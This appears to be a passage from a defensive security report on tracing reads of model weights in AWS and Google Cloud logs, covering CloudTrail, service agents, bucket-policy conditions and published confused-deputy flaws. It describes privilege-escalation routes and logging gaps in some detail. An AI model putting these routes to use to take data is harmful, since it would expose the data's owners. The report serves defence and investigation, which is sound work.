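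The originator is harder to find. With Lake Formation, Larch had to edit a trust policy before the log could include the role behind a query. Larch cannot edit the trust policy of a service-linked role, so it has no equivalent way to get a source identity recorded. Unless the service is designed to record one, Larch can only look for whoever turned the feature on.

### Service principals

A service can also read the file under its own name. AWS's *Restrict access to an Amazon S3 origin* gives a bucket policy that allows the principal cloudfront.amazonaws.com to perform s3:GetObject, with a condition that limits this to requests made for one distribution. CloudFront does not assume a role in Larch's account, and S3 does not check any user's permissions.

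For a request made this way, the type is AWSService and the userName field is absent because there is no user. AssumeRole entries also have the type AWSService when a service takes on a role, so an entry of this type shows that a service principal read a file only if the action is GetObject.

The fullest documented entry for a service acting under its own name concerns maintenance. S3 Tables is a form of S3 storage for database tables. AWS periodically merges a table's many small files into fewer large ones, a process called compaction, for which it has to read the customer's data and write it back. AWS gives a sample entry, abridged here:

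```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AWSService",
    "invokedBy": "maintenance.s3tables.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "eventName": "TablesMaintenanceEvent",
  "eventType": "AwsServiceEvent",
  "recipientAccountId": "111122223333",
  "serviceEventDetails": {"activityType": "icebergCompaction"}
}
```

The full entry also identifies the table and gives the time. CloudTrail treats it as a management event, so customers receive it by default and can find it in Event history. AWS can therefore log its own maintenance of a customer's data, even when nobody requested that particular job. However, the entry covers the whole operation and does not list the files that AWS read. Weights are also rarely stored in tables, so Larch would not get entries of this kind for part-01.

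An automatic search for these events should ignore case, because AWS gives the activity as "IcebergCompaction" in its instructions for recognising the entries, while the sample has "icebergCompaction".

The compaction entry includes a sharedEventID. When CloudTrail sends entries about one action to several accounts, it gives those entries the same sharedEventID. It omits the field when only one account receives an entry. A second account, presumably one of AWS's own, must therefore have received an entry about the compaction, which Larch could not read. The field is more useful when a partner company reads the weights from its own AWS account, because Larch can give the partner the ID and ask it to find the matching entry, which identifies the user.

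### The inScopeOf field

Because a service principal has the same name for every customer, the hardest thing to learn is whom the service was working for. CloudTrail has a newer field, inScopeOf, that could supply the answer. It can contain:

- sourceArn, the full name of the resource that led one service to call another.
- sourceAccount, the account that owns that resource.
- credentialsIssuedTo, the resource for which AWS issued the credentials.
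- issuerType, the kind of resource that credentialsIssuedTo names.

If CloudFront filled in the first pair, a read for somebody else's distribution would stand out at once, because sourceAccount would not be Larch's.

AWS does not appear to publish a list of the services that fill in inScopeOf. Its definition of the field gives Lambda (which runs short programs on demand) and ECS (which runs programs in containers) as examples. *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events*, by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, provides a third example, EC2, which rents out virtual machines. It reproduces an entry from July 2026 in which the field identifies an EC2 virtual machine. The entry records a network event, not a read of an object, but both kinds of event use the same identity fields.

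All three of these services run the customer's own programs, so the field is helpful for model servers, many of which run on EC2 or ECS under a role that dozens of machines may share. The entry could show which machine's credentials were used to fetch part-01. It would not prove that the file went to that machine, because credentialsIssuedTo depends on where AWS issued the credentials, and a thief could have copied them and used them elsewhere. No published source confirms that AWS fills in the field for backup, scanning or CloudFront.

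Larch might also find this fact in a CloudTrail event data store, which a customer can configure to include the condition keys that AWS evaluated when it authorised a request. If the bucket policy tests which account a service is working for, the record might include that account. CloudTrail does not add these keys to the files that a trail delivers or to Event history.

### Scoring the four routes

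The table gives the answers that a single S3 entry can provide, if Larch has turned on data events.

| Route | Is the read in the log? | Which service? | For which account or resource? | Who was the originator? | Where did the data go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward access session | Yes | Yes | The caller's account | The user, or only a role if the caller was using one | No |
| Service role | Yes for Lake Formation; unclear for replication | Yes, in current entries | The account that owns the role; sometimes the machine | Only if sourceIdentity is on and the service passes it along | No |
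| Service-linked role | No published sample | Yes | The account that owns the role | No documented field | No |
| Service principal | Depends on the service | Yes | Only if the service fills in inScopeOf | No | No |

None of the routes produces an attributable read under the definition used here. Forward access sessions come closest, lacking only the destination, but backup, replication and hosting cannot use them.

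To find the destination, Larch has to check the logs and settings of the service that read the file, which are sometimes enough. For example, replication settings name the destination bucket, and CloudTrail records changes to them as management events, along with the identity that made them. Larch can therefore learn where replicated weights went and who arranged it, provided it has kept the entry. CloudTrail's event history goes back only 90 days, so if an engineer created a replication rule in early March and Larch discovered the theft in late June, Larch would need a trail that was already running in March.

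The problem is worse with CloudFront. The owner of a distribution can log the addresses that download files from it, but if a stranger's distribution has read Larch's bucket, any such logs belong to the stranger.

### Reads with no data event

AWS does not seem to have published a single list of the reads by its own services that produce no data event. Its published material covers some cases but not others.

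Lifecycle rules, which move objects to cheaper storage or delete them after a set time, are the clearest case of actions that CloudTrail's object-level logging misses. AWS's *Lifecycle and Other Bucket Configurations* explains that this logging captures requests to S3's external endpoints, the addresses at which customers and other services reach S3, while lifecycle rules work through internal ones. The risk to weights is small, since the object either stays in the bucket or is deleted. But the explanation suggests that whether CloudTrail records another service's read depends on whether that service reaches the file through an external endpoint.

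For replication, AWS documents a CloudTrail event, InitiateReplication, and describes one of its fields, which counts the annotations on the source object when replication began. AWS does not say whether CloudTrail also records S3's read of the source object as a GetObject event. This omission matters more than it does in the lifecycle case because replication creates a complete second copy, possibly in another account.

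AWS's guides to S3 events and logging options do not describe the log entries that an inventory run or a malware scan produces either. A malware scanner needs to read the contents of objects, but an inventory should not, because it is a list of a bucket's objects with facts such as their sizes. Larch could find out what each service logs in its own account by putting a harmless test file in a bucket, running each service on it, and checking the resulting entries. It would have to repeat the test from time to time, because AWS changes these details, as it did for Lake Formation in February 2026.

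S3 also delivers no CloudTrail entries for certain requests that it refuses, although a refused request returns no data.

### S3 server access logs

S3 has its own, older log, the server access log, which customers turn on for each bucket. It contains one record per request. Delivery to a bucket is free, but customers pay for storage. AWS now also offers paid delivery to CloudWatch Logs, its service for searching logs.

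AWS recommends CloudTrail for recording what happens to objects, and it is better than server access logs for investigating a theft mainly because it is more reliable. AWS delivers server access logs on a "best-effort basis". Most records arrive within a few hours, but some may arrive much later, twice or not at all. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nobody read the file. CloudTrail also lets customers check by digital signature or hash that nobody has altered a log file, which server access logs do not.

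S3 server access logs contain some things that CloudTrail leaves out, including lifecycle transitions and requests with invalid credentials. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* includes a record for a checksum job, in which S3 reads an object to calculate a short number that changes if the object does. The record gives the job's ID and the account that requested it, but no network address or count of bytes sent, as one would expect if S3 read the object itself and the object never left S3. Copying an object produces two records, one for the read and one for the write.

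Each record also gives the number of bytes sent and the full size of the object. If a program fetches a 17 GB file in pieces, Larch can add up their sizes to see whether the program obtained the whole file.

The requester field identifies the reader, by name and account for a user and by name for a role. In a sample record dated April 2026 in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs*, the requester is a role called DataAnalystRole, and nothing shows which analyst was using it. Neither description of the format explains what the field contains when a service principal makes the request, and neither includes a counterpart to invokedBy. The server access log is therefore a poor substitute for CloudTrail for reads by AWS services.

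The server access log can identify a reader from another company's account more precisely than CloudTrail does. *Discrepancy Between CloudTrail and S3 Access Logs for GetObject Events*, a customer's question on AWS's public support forum, compares the two logs for one file that an outside user read in October 2024. CloudTrail gave the bucket's owner only the outside account's number, while the server access log gave the user's full name on AWS. AWS replied that the difference is a deliberate privacy boundary between accounts, which no setting can change, and suggested that the owner could instead require outsiders to take on a role in the owner's account. If Larch licenses its weights to a partner and lets the partner's staff read them from the bucket, the server access log may be the only log Larch has that identifies the individual.

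In February, AWS (2026) added the region each request came from to the end of its record. Larch might notice, for example, that a machine in Oregon had read a bucket whose normal readers are all in Virginia. The field contains only a dash for requests from outside AWS or over certain private connections, and for work such as lifecycle actions and checksum jobs. The field doesn't identify an account, so it narrows down where the weights first went without showing who received them.

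Larch can keep both logs and combine them. S3 generates an ID for each request, and both logs have a field for it, so a CloudTrail entry that names the service can be matched to a server access record that gives the bytes sent and the region.

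## Checks that tie an AWS service's request to the right customer

CloudTrail often doesn't record which customer an AWS service was working for, but S3 can check this before it releases a file. When a service makes a request under its own name, it can attach details of the customer, and Larch can write a bucket policy that checks them.

### The four source keys

AWS provides the details in four condition keys. Two concern organisations, which are groups of AWS accounts that one company manages together. A company can divide its organisation into units, such as one for production systems and one for testing.

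| Condition key | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| aws:SourceArn | The resource that led the service to make the request, such as one CloudFront distribution |
| aws:SourceAccount | The account that owns that resource |
| aws:SourceOrgID | The organisation that the account belongs to |
| aws:SourceOrgPaths | The account's position within the organisation, down to its unit |

AWS later added the two organisation keys for companies with so many accounts that a policy listing each one was hard to maintain and could exceed the size limit.

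The service sets these values, not the person who configured it, just as Example Corp's software supplies the external ID. In the CloudFront attack, the stranger chooses which bucket to name, but CloudFront writes the request to S3 and includes the ARN of the stranger's distribution, which contains the stranger's account number. According to AWS's reference guide to condition keys, aws:SourceAccount is available only when a service principal makes the call directly, so a request the stranger sends straight to S3 under their own name cannot contain it.

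### One bucket policy, without and with the condition

The CloudFront attack works if Larch's bucket policy contains this statement:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"Service": "cloudfront.amazonaws.com"},
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larch-weights/*"
}
```

S3 then receives two requests for the same file, one caused by Larch's distribution and one by the stranger's:

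| Fact about the request | Larch's distribution | Stranger's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | cloudfront.amazonaws.com | cloudfront.amazonaws.com |
| Action | s3:GetObject | s3:GetObject |
| Object | part-01.safetensors | part-01.safetensors |
| Account number in aws:SourceArn | 111122223333 | 777788889999 |

The statement tests only the facts in the first three rows, which are identical, so S3 releases the file both times. To prevent this, Larch adds a condition to the statement:

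```
"Condition": {
  "ArnEquals": {
    "aws:SourceArn":
      "arn:aws:cloudfront::111122223333:distribution/E1LARCH"
  }
}
```

Larch's own distribution still matches, but S3 refuses the request from the stranger's distribution because it doesn't match and no other statement allows the request. Even if the stranger knows the names of the bucket and the file and the ARN of Larch's distribution, they cannot make CloudFront send that ARN for a different distribution.

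Checking only the account would also stop the stranger, but anyone who can create a distribution in Larch's account could then open a second route to the weights. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention*, a page in the guide to its web-hosting service Amplify Hosting, calls checking the full ARN the most effective protection and suggests wildcards for any parts the customer does not know. Larch should keep its account number in the pattern, because a wildcard there would admit strangers again. An S3 bucket's ARN contains no account number, so when the source is a bucket, Larch should also check aws:SourceAccount.

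The key for organisational units is easy to misuse. It can hold several values, and such keys are usually tested with the ForAllValues operator, which returns true when there are no values. A stranger's account that belongs to no organisation has no path to put in the key, so it would pass. AWS's sample policy therefore also checks that the key is not empty.

With a service role, the check has to happen when the service requests the role. The service later reads from S3 as the role, and that read request does not include the source keys. The request for the role can include them, because the service makes it under its own identity. The condition therefore belongs in the role's trust policy, and AWS gives an example that limits a role to Amplify apps in one account. If Larch omits the condition from the trust policy, testing the source keys in its bucket policy will not make up for it.

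These conditions can also help after a theft. If the only policy statement that let CloudFront read larch-weights limited it to reads for one distribution, every successful read by CloudFront was for that distribution, even if the log entries do not identify it. Larch can then infer the answer to the third question, about the account or resource, if it can establish what the policy was at the time, which a trail's record of policy changes can show. The inference does not show who downloaded the file from the distribution or where it went next.

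Larch is less likely to find the source account in the log itself. AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys* lists the condition keys that a customer can add to an event data store. The list includes aws:SourceAccount and aws:SourceOrgID but not aws:SourceArn. AWS's key service, KMS, supports this feature, but S3 does not. This version of the guide covers AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, and the lists may differ elsewhere.

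### A rule for every bucket in the organisation

A company with hundreds of buckets will probably forget the condition on some of them. A resource control policy limits access to resources across an organisation, a unit or an account, whatever the bucket policies allow. It cannot grant access, so each bucket policy still has to allow the services the bucket needs.

AWS publishes a sample rule for S3. With an invented organisation ID for Larch, its main part is:

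```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:SourceOrgID": "o-larch12345"},
    "Null": {"aws:SourceAccount": "false"},
    "Bool": {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "true"}
  }
}
```

S3 denies a request only if all three conditions are true. The "Null" line is true when the request contains a source account. The last line is true when a service is acting under its own name. "IfExists" makes the organisation test true when the request contains no organisation ID, so a stranger cannot avoid the denial by using an account outside any organisation.

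| Reader | Does the rule deny the request? |
|---|---|
| Service working for an account in Larch's organisation | No |
| Service working for an account in another organisation | Yes |
| Service working for an account in no organisation | Yes |
| Service that supplies no source account, whoever it is working for | No |
| Service using a role or its caller's permissions | No |

The fourth row is the weak point. AWS exempts the requests in that row so that the rule does not break service integrations that do not require the key. A stranger cannot remove the key from a service's request, so the gap exists only where the service does not supply it.

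Suppose that a stranger gets such a service to read larch-weights. The organisation's rule does not apply, and the outcome depends on the bucket policy:

- If no statement allows the service, S3 refuses the request.
- If a statement allows the service and requires Larch's account number, S3 also refuses, because a missing number cannot match. But it refuses the service's work for Larch too, so Larch would probably have removed the condition to get the service working.
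- If a statement allows the service without a condition, S3 releases the file.

The rule therefore helps when an administrator has forgotten a condition, but not when the service made the condition impossible. AWS does not name these services in its explanation of the sample, and it refers customers to each service's documentation. Larch could also check a service by adding the condition to a test bucket and seeing whether the service still works.

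For the account that holds the weights, Larch could use the same rule without the "Null" line. S3 would then deny any service principal's request that did not contain Larch's organisation ID. Some features might stop working, but that is acceptable for a bucket that few services need to read. A service could still read the bucket on behalf of any account in Larch's organisation, such as a poorly guarded test account, unless the bucket policy had its own condition.

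### The exemption for AWS services

AWS also publishes a sample "data perimeter" policy, meant to limit a bucket to the company's own identities and expected networks. One of its statements denies reads, writes and listing to any identity outside the organisation, unless aws:PrincipalIsAWSService is true. That exempts every AWS service that acts under its own name, no matter which customer it is working for.

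The reason AWS gives is that some services have to use their own identities and connect from outside the customer's network. For example, if a company limited its log bucket to its own network without an exemption, CloudTrail could not deliver logs there.

Because of the exemption, the perimeter would not stop the stranger's CloudFront request if Larch had left the condition out of its bucket policy, though the exemption itself does not give any service access. Larch could narrow the exemption to CloudTrail, for example, with another key, aws:PrincipalServiceName, which identifies the service. But CloudTrail has the same service name whichever customer it is working for, so Larch would still need a source key to distinguish customers.

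### Checks that depend on the service

Some services, such as KMS, have their own safeguards. A KMS grant permits the use of a particular encryption key for certain operations. KMS can also tie encrypted data to an encryption context, a set of labels that a program must supply again to decrypt the data. If a grant is limited to a label containing one disk's ID, for instance, a service cannot use that grant to decrypt another disk. AWS says the grant and the context work together against confused-deputy attacks. For key policies that name a service principal, AWS also suggests using aws:SourceArn or aws:SourceAccount.

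Customers cannot edit the trust policies of service-linked roles, but AWS protects these roles in another way. Security Risk Advisors note that AWS does not let a user assign such a role to a service in a different account, so a stranger cannot give Larch's Macie role to Macie in the stranger's own account.

A policy condition cannot block a step for which AWS does not check permissions. Security Risk Advisors found such a step when they made a machine image, a template for new virtual machines, from an existing machine. AWS took snapshots of the machine's disks without checking whether the user had permission to take them, and CloudTrail recorded only the request for the image. AWS regarded this as expected behaviour, not a security fault. If a model server has weights on its disk, Larch should therefore treat permission to make an image of the server as permission to copy the weights.

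### When the policy has no condition

AWS's own default policies have lacked the condition that ties a request to the right customer. *Black Hat 2021* (2021), an article by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three such cases that the company's researchers found in ten days. CloudTrail and AWS Config, which records changes to resources' settings, could write one customer's logs into another's bucket. The Serverless Application Repository, a service for sharing small cloud applications, could read one customer's files on behalf of another, because AWS's default policy let it read every object in a bucket for any account.

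According to *Breaking the Isolation*, the slides from Wiz's conference talk (Tamari and Luttwak, 2021), Wiz reported the flaws on 30 November 2020 and AWS resolved them by 26 January 2021. For the repository, AWS added a condition to the policy it gave customers. For CloudTrail and Config, it restricted the folder names users could choose. The old CloudTrail policy had limited writes to a folder with the customer's account number in its path, but a stranger could evidently choose a path that satisfied it. Limiting where a service may write is therefore a poor substitute for checking which customer made the request.

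AWS could not correct customers' existing policies, so it emailed the customers and posted alerts in their accounts. Five months after the fix, Wiz surveyed a set of AWS environments. More than 90% of the buckets set up for the repository still had the unsafe policy, and more than 25% of environments still had the unsafe CloudTrail policy. These seem to be the only published measurements of missing conditions for service principals. Wiz does not give its sample size and concedes that the sample may not represent AWS customers in general. Wiz also describes "over 90% of customers" as still vulnerable, which is a broader claim than its figure for the repository's buckets supports. The survey is more than five years old, but it is good evidence that many customers do not act on an email.

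Wiz warned that an attacker could take data "without leaving a trace", but its article includes no log entries to support that. If the customer had turned on data events for the bucket, the logs might well have recorded the repository's reads. Those entries would have been easy to dismiss, because they would have named a service the customer had allowed to read the bucket. Wiz does not report whether AWS checked its own logs for earlier attacks.

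Customers can still make the same mistake with load balancers, which divide incoming traffic among several servers. Qualys' *Fortifying Your AWS Cloud Against Cross-Service Confused Deputy Attacks* describes a bucket policy that lets AWS's load-balancing service deliver logs without checking which account they come from. A stranger could fill the bucket with misleading logs or run up the owner's storage bill. The attack can only write to the bucket, so it would not expose weights, but the misleading logs could confuse an investigation into a theft.

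Qualys recommends that customers add a source account condition and limit the path in their own policies. It warns that the writes appear in the logs as coming from a trusted service. But in its example, the service puts the stranger's files in a folder named after the stranger's account number. An owner who lists the bucket's contents could therefore identify the account, even if the CloudTrail entries looked normal.

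### Roles that anyone could take on

A missing condition in a role's trust policy can do more damage than one in a bucket policy, because whoever takes on the role gets all its permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* (2024) reports this fault in roles created by AWS Amplify, a set of tools for building web and mobile applications. The roles trusted Cognito, AWS's sign-in service. The faulty trust policies lacked the condition naming the customer's identity pool, the group of users that Cognito served for that application, so a stranger could get access with a pool in another account.

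Between July 2018 and August 2019, Amplify's command-line tool created roles by default that strangers could use. From then until January 2024, Amplify exposed a role in this way if the developer removed the application's sign-in feature. A stranger could read or write anything the role had permission to read or write. Datadog found that some of its own customers had exposed roles with full access to S3.

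The researchers collected over 8,000 role ARNs from public code on GitHub in a few minutes and tried to assume each role. They do not report how many attempts succeeded. More than 90% of the vulnerable roles had similar names, which led the researchers to Amplify. Three vulnerable roles came from AWS's published code samples.

AWS corrected the command-line tool within a day of Datadog's report in January 2024, then went further than it had in 2021. According to AWS's *CVE-2024-28056* (2024), AWS now refuses requests from other accounts to take on these roles and refuses to create new roles with the fault. Customers therefore did not have to correct every old role to block other accounts. Datadog reported that someone could still misuse an old role through an identity pool in the same account if the pool allowed an older sign-in method.

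Customers could detect this attack in their CloudTrail logs, which recorded the identity pool ID in each request to assume a role. A pool that the customer did not own was a warning sign. Customers who had not set up a trail could look back only 90 days, though the fault had existed for more than five years. Neither Datadog nor AWS reports whether anyone had exploited it.

### When AWS's own check fails

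AWS services also make checks that customers cannot see. AppSync, which gives applications a single interface to several data sources, assumes roles to reach those sources. It was supposed to reject any role outside its user's account. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) describes an error in how AppSync parsed requests that let the researchers bypass this check and use a role in another account, if the role trusted AppSync and they knew its ARN.

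The attacker could do anything the role permitted, including reading and writing data. Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, and AWS fixed it on 6 September without customers needing to act. In Datadog's example, the role's trust policy named AppSync and had no condition. A condition checking the source account might have stopped the attack if AppSync supplied the key correctly, which is why AWS recommends the source keys even for services with other safeguards.

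This case shows that AWS can know much more than its customers. The sample CloudTrail entry for assuming the role lists AppSync as both the caller and the source of the request, and doesn't show the attacker's account. Datadog suggests looking for repeated denied requests, or for actions the role had never performed before. Neither check would detect an attacker who read the weights once through a role that already read them every day.

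AWS had better records. AWS (2022) reported that it had checked its logs back to AppSync's launch and found that only the researcher's own accounts were involved. Its internal logs must therefore link a use of a role to the account that caused it. AWS could answer the third question for every customer, but customers could not check the answer.

The security company Act found that Athena would show a user the text of other customers' recent queries. The flaw did not involve customers' policies. The researchers counted the rows without reading the text, and 2,590 of the 2,794 rows they received belonged to other accounts. A single response could include queries from 43 different identities. Act reported the flaw on 6 August 2026, and AWS had fixed it in every region by 10 August.

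The flaw exposed only the text of queries, which can contain personal data and table names, and not the query results or the underlying files. No customer setting would have prevented the exposure. The researchers read a table inside Athena and made no request to the other customers' resources, so those customers' CloudTrail logs would presumably contain nothing about it. Act does not report whether AWS found any earlier use of the flaw.

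### What the source keys do not cover

The source keys cannot stop a thief who has an outside company's credentials. Unlike the reports on AWS's services, *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes real attacks. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with the company Qubole to assume roles in several of its customers' accounts, collect secrets and access data in S3. The customers had created these roles to trust the Qubole account. The requests came from that account and not from a service principal, so they would have contained no source keys to test. CloudTrail's entries for assuming the roles can identify the outside account, but not the thief using it.

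The keys also identify only the customer behind a request, not the owner of the location where the service stores the data. In a bulletin of 10 September, AWS (2026) disclosed a fault in versions before 1.1.0 of a plugin for AWS Security Agent, which uses AI to review code. The plugin did not check who owned the bucket it used, so an attacker could predict the bucket's name, register it first and receive a customer's private source code, along with any credentials in it. Because the customer had asked for the review, a check on the source account would have passed even if the files went to the attacker's bucket.

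## Google service agents, their logs and the Vertex AI cases

On AWS, CloudFront reads every customer's bucket under the same name, so Larch has to add a condition to its policy to distinguish its own distribution from another customer's. Google Cloud builds much of this check into the identity. A Google service that needs a customer's files usually accesses them through a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages. Each project normally has its own agent for each service.

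Suppose that Larch keeps a second copy of its weights in a Cloud Storage bucket, in project number 445566778899, and uses Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. (Google now calls the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but most of the names below still use the old one.) Its main service agent has this address:

```
service-445566778899@gcp-sa-aiplatform.iam.gserviceaccount.com
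```

The number identifies the project the agent works for. If a stranger uses Vertex AI in another project, the service acts through an agent with a different number, and Larch has given that agent no access. The stranger therefore cannot repeat the CloudFront attack just by entering the name of Larch's bucket. The greater danger is inside the project, where someone with few permissions may be able to use the project's own agent to read the weights.

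### How an agent gets its access

Google usually creates a service agent when a customer first uses a service. For Vertex AI, it does so after the first background job, such as creating an endpoint (the address at which a model answers requests), according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. Google then automatically grants many agents a role on the whole project. Nobody at Larch has to approve the agent or choose its permissions.

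The agent is also easy to overlook. According to Google Cloud, it exists outside the customer's project, so it does not appear in the project's list of service accounts. The console page that shows who has permissions on the project also omits it unless an administrator ticks "Include Google-provided role grants". An engineer who checked that page before uploading the weights could conclude that only Larch's staff and programs had access.

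Google uses an account named service-agent-manager@system.gserviceaccount.com to grant roles to service agents, and each grant produces an audit log entry for a change to the project's policy. Larch can search the log for that account to find out when an agent gained access.

Larch can also ask Google to create an agent before Larch first uses the service. In that case Google grants the agent no role, so Larch has to grant one itself. Google advises customers to grant the usual role because the service may not work without it, but Larch could try a narrower one first. With Vertex AI, the command for this creates two agents but reports the address of only one, omitting the Custom Code Service Agent, which has some of the widest access.

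Google also recommends exempting service agents from rules that deny access to large groups of identities. This exemption can be narrower than the one in AWS's sample data perimeter, because a customer can limit it to the agents of its own project, folder (a group of projects) or organisation.

The Google APIs Service Agent, which runs internal processes, mainly for virtual machines, has had especially broad access. In projects created before April 2026, Google automatically gave it the Editor role, which Google Cloud describes as "highly permissive". In newer projects it normally gets a role for managing groups of machines, but it still gets the Editor role if the customer turns on Cloud Deployment Manager. Google suggests that customers check whether they can reduce the agent's permissions, so an older project may keep the Editor role until an administrator removes it.

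Service agents are easy to confuse with default service accounts, which Google also creates automatically. The default account for virtual machines, for example, has an address ending in "compute@developer.gserviceaccount.com". It belongs to the customer, whose own programs use it. If that address appears in a log entry for a read of the weights, Larch should look for a program on one of its machines rather than a Google service.

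### Several agents for one product

Google Cloud's *Service agents* gives nine service agents for Vertex AI. Six receive a role on the project automatically and three receive none. These three matter most here:

| Part of the address after the @ | Role | Work |
|---|---|---|
| gcp-sa-aiplatform | Vertex AI Service Agent | Loads uploaded models onto servers, among other tasks |
| gcp-sa-aiplatform-cc | Custom Code Service Agent | Runs the customer's own training code |
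| gcp-sa-aiplatform-re | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Runs AI agents that the customer has built |

An AI agent is a program in which a model decides what steps to take. A service agent is only an identity, though an AI agent on Vertex AI may act under one.

Because Vertex AI has several service agents, a log entry can show which part of it read a file, but Larch also has more addresses to watch. Google says it may add agents or change the form of their addresses at any time, so an alarm based on a fixed list will eventually miss some of them.

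The Custom Code agent is an example of how a permission can give more access than its name suggests. To start a training job with their own code, a user needs the permission aiplatform.customJobs.create. Google Cloud warns that this permission effectively gives the user editor-level access to the project's other active services, including Cloud Storage. An administrator at Larch could therefore refuse Ana direct access to the weights and still let her read them by allowing her to start training jobs.

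### The entry for a service agent's read

If Larch has turned on Data Access logs for Cloud Storage, the principalEmail field in the log entry for a read identifies the reader. When a service agent reads a file, this field contains the agent's address, not that of the person who started the job. Google Cloud says it "can be hard to tell" why an agent acted and on whose behalf.

Some service agents add a field, serviceDelegationHistory, to answer this. It can contain the originator, the agent, the service that the agent belongs to and the ID of the job. Google's example is a job that a user created through a BigQuery service for connecting to outside data. Abridged, with the agent's address shortened, it reads:

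```
"authenticationInfo": {
  "principalEmail": "bqcx-442188550395-jujw@...",
  "serviceDelegationHistory": {
    "originalPrincipal": "user:my-user@example.com",
    "serviceMetadata": [
      {"serviceDomain": "bigquery.googleapis.com"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The entry identifies both the agent and the user, which Larch would need to answer the fourth question. Google's description of the field includes a job ID, but even its full sample has none. Google publishes a list of the agents that fill in serviceDelegationHistory. Larch would have to check that list for each agent that can read its bucket, because an agent not on the list leaves only its own address.

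A field with a similar name, serviceAccountDelegationInfo, covers a different case, in which a person obtains temporary credentials for one of the customer's own service accounts and acts as that account. According to Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*, later log entries generally show both the account and the person who created the credentials. Someone who copies a service agent's existing credentials does not create new ones, so the entries would presumably name only the agent.

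Without serviceDelegationHistory, Larch can try to match the read to an earlier request. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists the Vertex AI operations recorded in the always-on Admin Activity log, which include starting a training or tuning job, uploading a model, deploying one to an endpoint and exporting one to a bucket. If Ana starts a job at 14:00 and the Custom Code agent reads part-01 at 14:03, her job is a reasonable explanation for the read.

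The match becomes doubtful when several people use the platform. If Ben starts another job at 14:01, both jobs may run under the same agent, and the log entry for the read may not show which job needed the file. When a server reloads a model in June, the most recent relevant request may be the deployment in March.

### Limits of the Cloud Storage log

Data Access logs are off by default, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* describes gaps that remain after a customer turns them on.

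The audit log omits access to public objects and changes made by lifecycle rules or Autoclass, a feature that moves objects between storage types according to use. When a bucket is moved to another location, the log records the start and end of the move as System Event entries.

The log also omits principalEmail and the network address when a logged-in user downloads an object through a web browser outside Google's console. Larch could see that somebody had downloaded part-01 without knowing who or from where, so it should not assume that an entry without a name came from a Google service. Google suggests a separate product, Cloud Storage usage logs, for public objects, lifecycle changes and browser downloads.

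Google's audit log also puts downloading an object, looking up its metadata (such as its size) and listing a bucket's contents in the same category, DATA_READ. An inventory program that looked up the sizes of 96 weight files could therefore produce 96 entries in the same category as those from a theft of the whole model. Customers can turn on a detailed mode that adds information about each request and response, which may distinguish downloads from metadata lookups. Larch could check by downloading a test file, then requesting only its metadata, and comparing the log entries.

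The log is more helpful than CloudTrail for copies made within Cloud Storage. Each copy produces a read entry and a write entry, and the read entry can include the destination bucket. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so Larch would know which bucket the file went to, though it might not know who owned it. If a program downloads the file and then uploads it elsewhere, the read entry doesn't include the destination.

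Callers can also add notes to the log by attaching up to four custom audit headers to a request. The headers might give a job name, a user or a reason, and Cloud Storage copies them into the log entry. Larch could have its model loader include a deployment number in every request, which would make legitimate requests easier to sort. But the caller writes the headers, so a thief could copy a real deployment number from an earlier request, and a header such as "user: Ana" is weak evidence that Ana made the request.

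For a typical read of part-01 by a Vertex AI service agent, the answers are these:

| Question | Answer from the entry |
|---|---|
| Is the read in the log? | Yes, if Larch has turned on Data Access logs, the object is not public and the file is in Larch's project |
| Which service? | Yes, from the agent's address |
| For which account or resource? | The project, from the number in the address; usually not the endpoint or job |
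| Who was the originator? | Only if the agent fills in serviceDelegationHistory |
| Where did the data go? | The destination bucket for a copy within Cloud Storage; otherwise no |

The third answer is better than the AWS answer for a service principal, which depends on whether the service fills in inScopeOf. For most reads, though, the fourth and fifth questions are as hard to answer on Google Cloud as on AWS.

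### Tenant projects

Vertex AI does much of its work outside the customer's project, in what Google calls tenant projects. These are a kind of provider-operated account, which Google owns and uses to run a service for a customer. They contain the machines, accounts and buckets the service needs.

*ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how a tuned model moves between projects. Vertex AI tunes the model in one tenant project and runs the customer's code in another. It then registers the finished model in the customer's project and runs it in a third tenant project. The researchers found copies of every deployed model in that third project's buckets.

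Larch may therefore have one copy of its weights in a bucket it controls and another in a bucket Google controls. Data Access entries for the second copy go to Google's project, so Larch would not see them even if it had turned on every logging option. Access Transparency, Google's separate log of what its staff do, would not show most of these reads either, because software makes them.

### From a small permission to every bucket

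Security researchers have repeatedly used a limited permission on Vertex AI to gain a service agent's access to the whole project. They did this in test projects, and none reports a real theft.

In November 2024, Unit 42 researchers Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty (The Hacker News, 2024) showed that a single permission, aiplatform.customJobs.create, let them run code as the Custom Code agent. The agent could create storage buckets, read and delete any bucket in the project, and read every BigQuery table.

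*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a January article from the security company XM Cyber, describes an attack that reached the same agent from what looks like an even weaker position. The attack targeted Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads machine learning work across a group of machines. A user needed only permission to list these groups and view their details. Both permissions are part of the Vertex AI Viewer role, which an administrator might give to someone who only has to check on jobs. Through the console, such a user could get full control of the group's main machine and access to the Custom Code agent's credentials.

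Those credentials could read and write Cloud Storage and BigQuery, but they could not do everything the agent's role allowed. A Google access token has scopes, which limit the kinds of service it can be used with, and this token's scopes blocked operations on other accounts. Without that limit, the agent's role might have let the researchers obtain tokens for Larch's own service accounts.

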